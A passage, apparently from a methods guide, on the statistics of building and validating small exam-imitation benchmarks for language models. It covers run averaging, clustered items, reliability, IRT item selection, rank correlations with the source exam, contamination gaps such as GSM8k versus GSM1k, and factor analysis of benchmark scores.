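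Averaging may help more than this in practice. Wang found that when models are paired on the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant with unpaired single runs, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. With 40 items, these thresholds would be about twice as large.

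It is a mistake to treat ten runs of 40 items as 400 items. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains why with a model that gives the same answers every time. Further runs add no information about it, yet any gap will eventually become significant in a test that counts every answer as independent. The mistake is most tempting with small benchmarks, because people often run them many times. As of autumn 2025, for example, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index included ten runs of the 30 AIME25 problems. The right method is to average each item's results over the runs and compute the standard error from the 40 averages.

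Some teams instead lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn prediction noise into data noise, which averaging cannot reduce. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature triples the smallest achievable variance.

It is often unclear which kind of noise published error bars cover. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per task, reports one interval for the choice of tasks and another for run-to-run variation, and uses paired tests to compare models. A small team can do the same. If it has room for only one interval, it should report the one for the choice of questions, because an imitation benchmark is meant to support conclusions about more than its own 40 questions.

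### Items that share a passage or template

Forty items also carry less information than the formulas imply if several share a passage, a diagram or a template. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller calculated standard errors that allow for such groups. They were about three times as large as the ordinary standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger for RACE-H, another reading test.

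In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from each template. One small mathematics model answered sets of 100 problems. Its score had a standard deviation across sets of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

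The usual way to allow for this is the design effect. If each source supplies *m* items and the correlation between items from the same source is *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

In Qiu's data *ρ* was about 0.74. If the invented team made its 40 items from ten templates with the same *ρ*, the factor would be 3.2, and the 40 items would be worth only about 12 independent ones. Qiu found a much lower correlation, with a typical value of 0.037, among tasks from the same project in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects.

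A benchmark with few sources gives a poor estimate of its own *ρ*. When Qiu resampled whole templates in the ten-template sets, the intervals still contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu recommends taking *ρ* from earlier results on similar material. Writing only one item per template is simpler. If the source exam has several questions per passage, the imitation must too, but its writers can use many short passages rather than a few long ones.

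### A real benchmark with four multiple-choice mathematics questions

Real exams can be even smaller than the invented benchmark. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) uses all the publicly released questions for ninth-grade students from Japan's 2022 national assessment. There are 21 in science (11 multiple-choice), 14 in mathematics (4 multiple-choice) and 9 in Japanese (5 multiple-choice). Each multiple-choice set has fewer than the 15 items that Arawjo's software requires before it reports any statistics.

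Mathematics has only four multiple-choice questions, so each answer changes the score by 25 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 100% and GPT-5 scored 75%, but they are one question apart, which is too small a difference to show that GPT-4o is better. Of the 11 models tested, three got all four questions right, seven got three right and one got one right. The Wilson interval for three correct answers out of four is 30% to 95%.

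The larger gaps are only slightly more reliable. In science, GPT-5 got 10 of the 11 multiple-choice questions right and GPT-4o got 5. Even if GPT-5 was right on every question that GPT-4o answered correctly, the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.06. Averaging over models does not solve the problem. When Takami and colleagues removed the images, average accuracy on the multiple-choice mathematics questions fell from 83.3% to 77.8% across nine models. All nine models answered the same four questions, and the total number of correct answers fell from 30 to 28.

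With 928,509 students, the human results are much more precise, and the percentage who answered an item correctly has a margin of about a tenth of a percentage point. These results show how hard each question is for students, but they do not narrow the interval around a model's score. Takami and colleagues acknowledge that a single year's questions limit statistical power, and they plan to add other years. Anyone building an imitation benchmark can write more items instead of waiting for new exam papers.

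### Reliability and what it does to correlations

Standard errors describe one model's score. Reliability describes how well a test separates a group of models, and it too depends on the number of items. If a test becomes *k* times as long, true differences between total scores grow *k*-fold, so their variance grows by *k*². The errors partly cancel out, and their variance grows only by *k*. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula, in which *r* is the reliability of the original test:

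new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If a 40-item benchmark has a reliability of 0.80, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.50 for ten such items and 0.94 for 160. Two of the four blueprint topics have only ten items, which is a good reason not to rank models on a single topic. The formula assumes that the added items are as good as the existing ones, so adding 120 hastily written items would not raise the reliability to 0.94.

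Low reliability also makes two tests appear to agree less than they should. Random errors in the two sets of scores have nothing to do with each other, so they dilute the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Suppose the invented models' scores on the imitation and the source exam correlate at 0.76, and the tests' reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.90 respectively. The estimated correlation without measurement error is 0.76/√0.72, or about 0.90. If the imitation had only ten items, the same underlying agreement would produce an observed correlation of about 0.60, and the team might wrongly conclude that the two tests measure different things.

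This correction for attenuation magnifies the uncertainty in the observed correlation, which is already large with 12 models, and it can give values above 1 if the reliabilities are too low. The results should therefore include both the observed and the corrected correlation.

The team can estimate reliability from a single round of testing by scoring the odd and even items separately, correlating the two halves across models, and applying the Spearman–Brown formula with *k* = 2. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did this for a personality questionnaire written for LLMs and found values from 0.927 to 0.995. It also found that the models' results hardly changed between repeated runs, but cautions that this stability applies to the same 25 models, not to a new sample.

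Reliability depends on which models take the test. In the first invented example, scores had a variance of 36, of which 9 was error, so the reliability was 0.75. If the team tested only models of similar strength, the variance might be 12. With the same items and the same error of 9, the reliability would then be 3/12, or 0.25. Adding a few very weak models would increase the variance and make the benchmark look highly reliable, even if it could not separate the models that people want to compare.

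*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows a similar problem with KR-20, a common reliability coefficient for items scored right or wrong. The coefficient was 0.5223 for a set of answers graded by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for the same answers with error-free grades. It reflected the set of answers and gave almost no information about the grader's accuracy. A benchmark's reliability should therefore be reported with a list of the models whose answers were used to calculate it.

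### Ceiling effects

Models' scores also bunch together when a test is too easy for them. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied IRT to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had estimated abilities well above 3.0 on the same scale. The exact values are uncertain because they come from only 12 models, but newer models will have made the problem worse.

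For example, suppose a test has 40 items, each with a difficulty of 0, average discrimination and no guessing. A model with an ability of 3 would get about 38 right, and a much stronger model with an ability of 4 would get about 39. One ambiguous question or wrong answer key could reverse their order.

Harder items would separate such models better, but if they are harder than the source exam's, the scores no longer support the level claim. And if the best models would get nearly everything right on the source exam too, a faithful imitation should also fail to separate them. The team can report that these models have reached the ceiling, and put any harder questions in a separate set with its own score.

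### Choosing the most informative items

IRT also offers a way to get more precision from fewer items. An item provides the most information about a model that has an even chance of answering it correctly. In a version of IRT without guessing, an item's information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is its discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of answering correctly. The item provides about a fifth as much information when *P* is 0.95 as when *P* is 0.5.

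*tinyBenchmarks* (2024), an early application to LLMs, replaced large benchmarks with fixed sets of about 100 items each. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues instead chose items separately for each model. They first estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 earlier models. A new model then answered one item at a time. After each answer, the program updated its estimate of the model's ability and picked the most informative item left.

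They tested the method on six models at many stages of training. They measured validity by how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. With 50 items, the average distance was 15.2 places for the plain score on randomly chosen items, 11.1 for IRT scores on random items, and 8.8 for the full method. With 500 items, the figures were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so the gain is largest for short tests. With 100 items, the average distance was 8.7 for the full method and 9.8 for tinyBenchmarks. The full method almost never picked items with wrong answer keys, because these tend to have low discrimination.

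A team with only 40 items lacks what this method needs. Hofmann and colleagues chose their 50 items from much larger benchmarks, whereas the team has no items beyond its 40 to choose from. It also has only 12 answers per item from which to estimate difficulty. If six of the 12 models answer an item correctly, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 25% to 75%, and discrimination is even harder to estimate.

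Even a large set of earlier results goes out of date. Hofmann and colleagues point out that IRT gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the earlier models solved. A stronger model quickly reaches these items, and the method can then no longer distinguish them by difficulty. The researchers recommend refitting the estimates regularly with results from new models.

Because running more models is expensive, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, judge methods for estimating item properties partly by how many models each method needs. They used more than 80 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics sets that include one of 40 items and two of 30. A small team could do something similar with cheap open models and use the answers to help find faulty items, such as one that the stronger models get wrong more often than the weaker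 ones. The difficulty estimates would be less useful, because every leading model may correctly answer an item that only some small models get right.

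## Comparing models' scores on the benchmark and on the original exam

The most direct way to check an imitation benchmark is to give the same models both tests. The invented team would run its 12 models on the admissions exam as well. Comparing the models' order on the two tests gives evidence about the ranking claim, and comparing their scores gives evidence about the level claim.

### Running both tests the same way

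Exam scores copied from developers' reports may not be comparable with a team's own benchmark scores, because scores depend a good deal on how testers run a model. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the experiments behind GSM-Symbolic, the template-based mathematics problems that Qiu also studied. On the same base questions, the small model Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 48% in the original study and 38% in the repeat, while phi-2, also a small model, scored 53% and 60%. The gaps between question sets changed too. Gemma-7B's score fell by 24 points from the base questions to the new variants in the original study, but by 0.3 points in the repeat. A mix-up in the original results may explain part of this difference, because they give Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version identical scores on the variants.

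The team therefore has to run both tests itself, with the same model versions, instructions, tools and scoring rules. Web search should be off, because a model could look up the answers to a published exam but not those to the imitation. A tight limit on answer length would lower scores more on whichever test needs longer solutions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, raised the limit from 256 to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) because the default cut some models off mid-solution. They also began every prompt with five worked examples from the older of their two problem sets. This might have favoured that set, so they repeated the comparison with examples from elsewhere and found the same overall pattern.

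### Measuring order and level

Let *x* be a model's score on the imitation and *y* its score on the exam, with averages *x̄* and *ȳ* over all the models. The Pearson correlation is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²).

The correlation *r* equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The formula uses only each score's distance from its test's average, so a difference between the two averages does not affect *r*. If three models score 80%, 70% and 60% on the imitation and 60%, 50% and 40% on the exam, *r* is exactly 1 although the imitation is 20 points easier. It is also 1 if the exam scores are 60%, 55% and 50%, although the gaps between models are then half as large on the exam as on the imitation.

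Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies Pearson's formula to the models' ranks. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) favours ranks for comparing models, because the size of individual scores affects Pearson's *r*. Kendall's τ instead counts the pairs of models that the two tests put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders. If the tests agree on 55 of the 66 pairs and disagree on 11, τ is (55 − 11)/66, or 0.67.

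For the level claim, the team needs the average gap between the two scores and a measure of how much the gap varies from model to model. Scores can match closely in level and still put the models in the wrong order. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short benchmarks meant to reproduce the results of two expensive ones. One agent's benchmark gave scores off by only 3 points on average, but it put just 43% of the pairs of models in the right order, below the 50% expected by chance.

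The average gap has a margin of error that adding models hardly reduces. Every model answers the same items, so an unusually easy set of 40 raises all 12 scores. If the share of models answering an item correctly has a standard deviation of 30 points across items (an invented figure), the standard error is 30/√40, or 4.7 points, for the average over 40 benchmark items and 30/√100, or 3.0 points, for the average over 100 exam questions. The margin of error on the gap is then 1.96 × √(4.7² + 3.0²), or about 11 points. A team that found its benchmark 10 points easier than the exam could not rule out that the two sets of writers produce equally hard questions on average.

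### What 12 models can show

Suppose the 12 invented models' scores on the two tests correlate at 0.76. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, its sampling error is lopsided, and the usual remedy is Fisher's transformation,

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

With *n* independent models, *z* has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). Here *z* is 1.00 and its standard error is 1/√9, or 0.33, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.34 to 1.65. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from 0.33 to 0.93, or from a weak relation to a very close one. With 50 models it would be 0.61 to 0.86. The interval is also narrower when the correlation is high. For *r* = 0.98 with 12 models, it is 0.93 to 0.99.

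Papers often give a *p*-value instead, but it is usually evidence only against a correlation of zero. Few people would expect zero, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. A tiny *p*-value also doesn't mean that the result is stable. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models forecast the effects of changes at companies, ranked 12 models on its benchmark and again on real changes. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 (*p* = 0.0002), but leaving out two changes at US banks lowered it to 0.73.

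Like reliability, the correlation depends on how much the models differ in strength. Suppose the two tests measure exactly the same ability, with random errors of 7 points on the 40 items and 4.5 points on the 100. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation is

225 / √((225 + 49)(225 + 20)) = 0.87.

If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the same formula gives 0.43 for the same questions. A few very weak models can therefore inflate a correlation, just as they inflate reliability, by widening the spread of scores.

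The formula for the interval assumes that the models are independent cases, but two versions of one model share much of their training and tend to score alike on both tests. In the extreme case, where 12 models are six pairs of near-duplicates, they carry only as much information as six models, and the interval around 0.76 runs from −0.13 to 0.97. Models from different companies can also resemble each other. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and the open model Qwen3.5-27B tended to score lower on the same papers among 18 Vietnamese exams, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

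Using one model per family is safest. If the team includes several, it could estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole families, keeping each family's scores together. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) resampled whole models in this way and treated the intervals from only six or seven models as exploratory.

The models should also score well above guessing and well below full marks on both tests. A model at 25% on four-option items is mostly guessing, so including it widens the range of scores without showing whether the items separate competent models. Models near full marks narrow the range. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), one machine-written question set was so easy that accuracy hardly varied between models, and its rank correlation with the human-written set was only 0.753. The strongest current models may well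 score near full marks on an admissions exam, so the team will probably need smaller ones. It should choose them by their results on a third test, because choosing by benchmark scores would tend to select models that had been lucky or unlucky on the benchmark.

### Deciding what counts as good agreement

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) uses published results from dozens of benchmarks to study how such comparisons go wrong. The agreement between two chat benchmarks, LMSys Arena and MT-Bench, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models compared. Agreement was lower among models of neighbouring rank than among models picked at random, especially in small sets.

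They give four pieces of advice, which they have also built into a software package called BenchBench.

- Use at least 10 models, sampled at random across sizes, designs and training methods.
- Report agreement at several levels of detail, such as among 5, 10 and 20 models of neighbouring rank.
- Compare the new benchmark with an average of several established ones.
- Judge the result against how well other benchmarks agree with the same reference, and not against a fixed cut-off.

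Comparisons that followed the advice on models, references and cut-offs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.31.

Fixed correlation cut-offs remain common. *Benchmark^2* (2026), for example, calls an average Kendall correlation above 0.7 high. Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson correlations ran about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations for the same pairs of benchmarks, so a cut-off set for one coefficient is wrong for the other. They instead count a benchmark as agreeing with the reference if its correlation with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks.

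An average of many benchmarks is the wrong reference for a team that wants to match one exam, although an average over several past papers of that exam would be better than a single paper. The exam also provides a better baseline than other benchmarks do. *BenchBrowser* (2026) uses as its baseline the agreement between model rankings on a full question set and on a subset of it. The invented team could draw 40 of the 100 exam questions to fit its blueprint, correlate the models' scores on them with their scores on the other 60, and repeat this many times. It would then correlate the models' scores on the imitation with their scores on the same sets of 60. An imitation that reaches 0.76 is doing nearly as well as real questions if those typically reach 0.80, but poorly if they reach 0.95.

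Comparing the benchmark with a simple baseline, such as ranking the models by price, is also useful, because an imitation benchmark that did no better would be of little use for ranking. *RehearsalBench* put 89% of model pairs in the right order, and ranking by price put 67% in the right order.

### An unpublished entrance exam compared with MMLU

*Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison between an exam and a similar set of questions. It uses 1,003 multiple-choice questions from the entrance course for people over 25 at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university. The questions cover 11 subjects and date from 2009 to 2022. UNED does not usually release the answers, so models should have seen few of the answers before. Professional translators put the questions into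 English.

For comparison, the researchers took 2,822 MMLU questions from ten subjects at about the same level. Most published MMLU results come from prompts with worked examples, so the researchers ran the 12 models on both sets themselves, with the same instructions and no examples. They scored the answers with Cohen's kappa, which here is the same as the correction for guessing, so random guessing scores 0 on average and all correct answers score 1.

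| Model | Entrance exam | MMLU subset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.79 | 0.78 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.75 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.67 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.52 | +0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.56 | 0.54 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | +0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.39 | +0.07 |
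| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | 0.23 | +0.18 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.13 | +0.19 |
| Leniachat-Gemma 2B | 0.15 | 0.06 | +0.09 |

The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.98. Only two of the 66 pairs of models are ranked differently by the two tests, and one further pair is tied on MMLU. The scores themselves match less well. The average difference is only 0.05, but it is close to zero for the three strongest models and almost 0.2 for two of the weakest, so one score can't be converted into the other by subtracting a constant. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that the entrance questions may be easier on average, or that models had seen variants of them. They searched the web and found a few past papers with the right answers highlighted. Neither suggestion explains why the strongest models scored about the same on both tests. The weaker models may also have struggled with the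 form of the MMLU questions, a possibility the study did not examine.

They infer from the high correlations that a small dataset is diverse and representative enough to measure performance by subject. That is reasonable for the overall ranking of these 12 models. But the models range from one that barely beats guessing to the best of early 2024, and almost any sensible test would produce a high correlation across so wide a range. By the formulas for reliability and attenuation, a test of 40 questions drawn from the same bank would still correlate with the MMLU subset at roughly 0.88, even though it could not separate models of similar strength. Among the five models from Llama 3 70B down to Llama 3 8B, the correlation in the full data is also 0.88, but with so few models its confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.99.

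The inference about individual subjects is even weaker, because the 0.98 describes averages over all subjects. Advanced Mathematics has only 24 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points. That is far too few questions to support the study's interpretation of Claude 3 Opus's failing mark in that subject as a sign that even the best models lacked true reasoning ability.

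MMLU and the Spanish exam are also independent question banks, neither written to imitate the other. If models' scores on two unrelated sets of questions can correlate at 0.98, a correlation that high between an imitation and its source is not evidence that the imitation is close.

### How contamination creates a gap in level

When a source exam is public, models may have seen its questions and answers in training, which can raise their exam scores above their scores on an equally hard imitation. Suppose a model would answer a proportion *p* of unseen exam questions correctly and remembers the answers to a proportion *q* of the exam. It will score *q* + (1 − *q*)*p* on average, so memory adds *q*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.30, the model scores 72% on the exam and 60% on unseen questions.

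An imitation that is easier than the exam shifts the gap in the opposite direction. If the invented team's items were 12 points easier than the exam's, this model would score 72% on both tests because two errors would cancel out. The trials with people described earlier are therefore necessary even when the models' scores match.

The formula also shows that memorizing exam questions raises a strong model's score only slightly. A model with *p* = 0.95 that has memorized 30% of the exam gains 1.5 points, so a small gap for a leading model is poor evidence that it was not trained on the exam.

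The best-known test for such a gap is GSM1k, which Scale AI commissioned in 2024 to mirror GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. Human writers, working without language models, wrote new problems that took the same number of steps to solve as the old ones. Checkers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer and discarded it if their answer differed. Zhang and colleagues then selected 1,205 problems so that the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8k.

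Several tests compared the new GSM1k problems with those in GSM8k. When 19 people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a set of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k. The new problems seemed slightly easier, but with so few people the difference has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 problems, so this trial could have missed a modest difference in difficulty. Two models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets, but models that old solve so few problems that a gap would hardly show.

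Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. With about 1,200 problems in each set, random variation in the choice of questions would rarely produce a gap of more than 3.5 points. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no gap. A difference in difficulty alone does not fit this pattern well, because harder problems should lower the scores of comparable models alike, and some models at every level of performance showed no gap.

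Memorisation seems to explain only part of the gap. A model should assign unusually high probability to text it has memorised, so Zhang and colleagues compared the probability each model gave to the GSM8k questions with the size of its gap. Models that gave the questions higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps. The paper reports a figure of 0.36, which it calls a correlation in one place and a squared correlation in another, but either would leave most of the variation in the gaps unexplained. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B gave the questions the highest and lowest probabilities of all the models but had similar gaps. A mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning had a large gap but gave the questions a fairly low probability.

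Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without showing it the test questions, for instance by training on similar problems or by keeping the version that scores best. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI mixed some of GSM8k's published training problems into GPT-4's training data, after checking that the test problems were not among them. Such training can make scores on the public set a poor predictor of performance on problems in another style.

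Later work has not settled what causes the gap. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that scores alone cannot show whether it comes from memorisation, imperfect matching, some unmeasured way in which GSM1k is harder, or models having adapted to GSM8k's surface conventions. As an easy check on the matching, the paper proposes testing whether a classifier that uses only surface features can tell the two sets apart. If the classifier cannot, the writers matched those features well.

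Most exams have a new paper every year, so the hypothetical team could also test its models on an old paper and on one published after the models' training ended. If the models score higher on the old paper than on the imitation, but do not on the new paper, contamination is the most likely cause, provided that human candidates found the two papers about equally hard. If they score higher on both papers by the same margin, the imitation is probably too hard.

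### TrackingAI's private and public IQ tests

The website TrackingAI.org gives models two IQ-style tests. The public one is Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, which has 35 visual puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Maxim Lott, who runs the site's tests, wrote the private one. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, Lott kept its questions offline to address concerns that models had trained on the public test. In April 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported these results from the site.

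| Model | Public test | Private test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro, text version | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o1 Pro, image version | 86 | 97 | −11 |

*IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, a short conference paper by Jaš, tracks the site's best scores from May 2024 to September 2025. They rose from about 80 to 140 on the public test and from about 70 to 125 on the private one. Older models also did better on the public test than on the private one, which Jaš takes as a sign of contamination.

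Contamination is a plausible cause of the gap, since the public puzzles have long been online, but the private test may also be harder. Both sets of scores are on a scale where the human average is 100, but without the same people's results on both tests, we can't tell whether 116 on one is equivalent to 116 on the other. CryptoSlate notes that the site did not explain how it converts answers to IQ points and gave no error bars. CryptoSlate's own account of the method is also unreliable, since it describes answer options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which belong in an opinion survey, not a puzzle test.

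Weak models might also score higher on the public test without having seen it, because Mensa Norway reports scores only from 85 to 145, while the private scores go down to about 60. Chance affects the scores too. A range of 60 IQ points over at most 35 puzzles makes each puzzle worth at least 1.7 points on average, so four lucky answers add about seven points. The site averages each model's last seven attempts, but the average still depends on which puzzles the test happens to contain.

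The gaps in the table range from −11 to 31, so a conversion error that shifted every private score by the same amount cannot fully explain them. Contamination could cause this variation, but so could noise or differences in format that affect some models more than others. Giving both tests to the same people would help most to explain the gaps.

The public score has since become harder to interpret. In spring 2026, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150, which is higher than a person can get on the test. The article mentions the private test but gives no score for it.

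### Other comparisons of an imitation with its source

Few studies seem to have given the same models both a human exam and a benchmark built to imitate it. The closest ones compare models' scores on an existing benchmark and an imitation of it, and their results are mixed.

*YourBench* (2025) comes close to this comparison, because MMLU consists of exam-style questions. It generated new questions from Wikipedia articles for seven MMLU subjects and tested eight models on both versions. The new questions were harder. Scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.38 across the 56 combinations of model and subject. Averages correlated at 0.96, and *YourBench* concludes that the new questions preserve the models' ranking perfectly. However, the 0.96 is based on seven data points, which gives an interval from 0.77 to 0.99. It is also unclear what was averaged, since there were eight models and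 seven subjects. The low correlation by subject is another reason to report only total scores from a small imitation.

Faulty items can also lower scores on machine-written tests. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), a manual check of 80 generated questions found three with wrong keys and three with no correct option. At that rate, a 40-item benchmark would contain three faulty items, and a model that made no mistakes would lose up to 7.5 percentage points.

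A model may have an advantage on questions it wrote. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared machine-written and human-written questions for testing systems that look up documents before answering. The two sets of questions mostly identified the same settings of one system as best, but they ranked different language models inconsistently, possibly because GPT-4o wrote the machine-written questions and was also one of the models tested. The invented team should leave out any model that helped write the benchmark's items, or report that model's score separately.

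The study by Zhu and colleagues is the most systematic, although its sources are sets of programming and command-line tasks rather than exams. Five AI agents each had 16 hours per source to write about 50 new tasks that would rank models in the same order as the source. They could see how seven models had done on the source and revise their tasks until the rankings matched. The researchers then collected new answers from those seven models and from three others that the agents had not seen.

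Across the ten finished benchmarks, the rank correlation with the source ranged from −0.19 to 0.59. With only ten models, even the confidence interval for 0.59 includes zero. Average scores ranged from 21 points below the source to 34 points above it, and on six of the ten benchmarks the differences between models were less than half as large as on the source. The ten models were all fairly strong, which by itself lowers correlations. The agents were also imitating long practical tasks, which are harder to imitate than multiple-choice questions.

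A benchmark written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly ordered 70% of the pairs among the seven models its author could see, but only 14% of the pairs that included a new model. An exam imitation could fail on new models in the same way if a team rewrites items until its 12 models' benchmark scores agree with their exam scores. The team should therefore hold back several models for a final check.

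## Testing whether the agreement is specific to the competence

An imitation benchmark may correlate highly with its source exam because stronger models do better on nearly everything, rather than because it tests the competence the exam is meant to measure. A logic benchmark, for example, may correlate with a law exam no more strongly than with a chemistry quiz.

### How one factor can connect unrelated tests

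Researchers study this problem with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors that could produce the correlations among many tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how the method carries over from psychology, with benchmarks in place of questions and models in place of the people who answer them.

In the simplest version there is only one factor. With every test rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a model's score on a test is

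*x* = λ*g* + *e*.

*g* is the model's position on the factor, λ is the test's loading, or how strongly scores on that test depend on the factor, and *e* is everything specific to the test, including random error. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate at 0.72, whatever their subjects. One factor is not enough if, for example, mathematics tests correlate with each other more strongly than their loadings predict.

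On most collections of benchmarks, a single factor explains much of the variation in models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Both analyses used scores published by Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent confirmations.

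*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found a single factor, but HumanEval, the set of programming problems, correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The paper accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, so this figure may be very imprecise.

Exam-style benchmarks in particular tend to agree with one another. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) grouped 37 benchmarks by how similarly they ranked 52 small models. Six exam-style benchmarks, including MMLU, fell into one group, and five of the six correlated with one another above 0.7. The exception was GAOKAO-bench, which takes its questions from China's national university entrance exam.

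Zan and colleagues conclude that LLMs have a distinct examination ability. But in the three exam benchmarks they broke down by subject, the rankings on individual subject areas closely matched the overall rankings. The grouping of exam benchmarks may therefore reflect general ability, or skill at exam questions, more than knowledge of any subject. Benchmarks labelled as testing the same skill also sometimes disagreed. Three summarising benchmarks fell into three different groups, and one test of common sense correlated at only 0.2 and 0.06 with two others.

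### Whether the general factor is only model size

Zan and colleagues included only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters because they expected size to dominate the rankings otherwise. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis released in February 2026, Kearns examined how much of the general factor is due to model size. Kearns used 4,395 models' scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The scores covered 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes counting objects, detecting sarcasm and solving logic puzzles.

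The correlation between two tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns removed the part of each task's scores that size predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48, three quarters of its original value. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks.

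Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities, and these capabilities produce the scores, along with errors particular to each task. The model also assumes that scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve, from the level of guessing to 100%. To fit it, Kearns converted each score *s* on a task with a guessing score of *c* into

log((*s* − *c*) / (1 − *s*)).

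The new model had three main factors instead of one dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first is mainly associated with simple counting and parsing, the second with tasks such as spotting sarcasm or judging causes, and the third with keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies was a proxy for model size.

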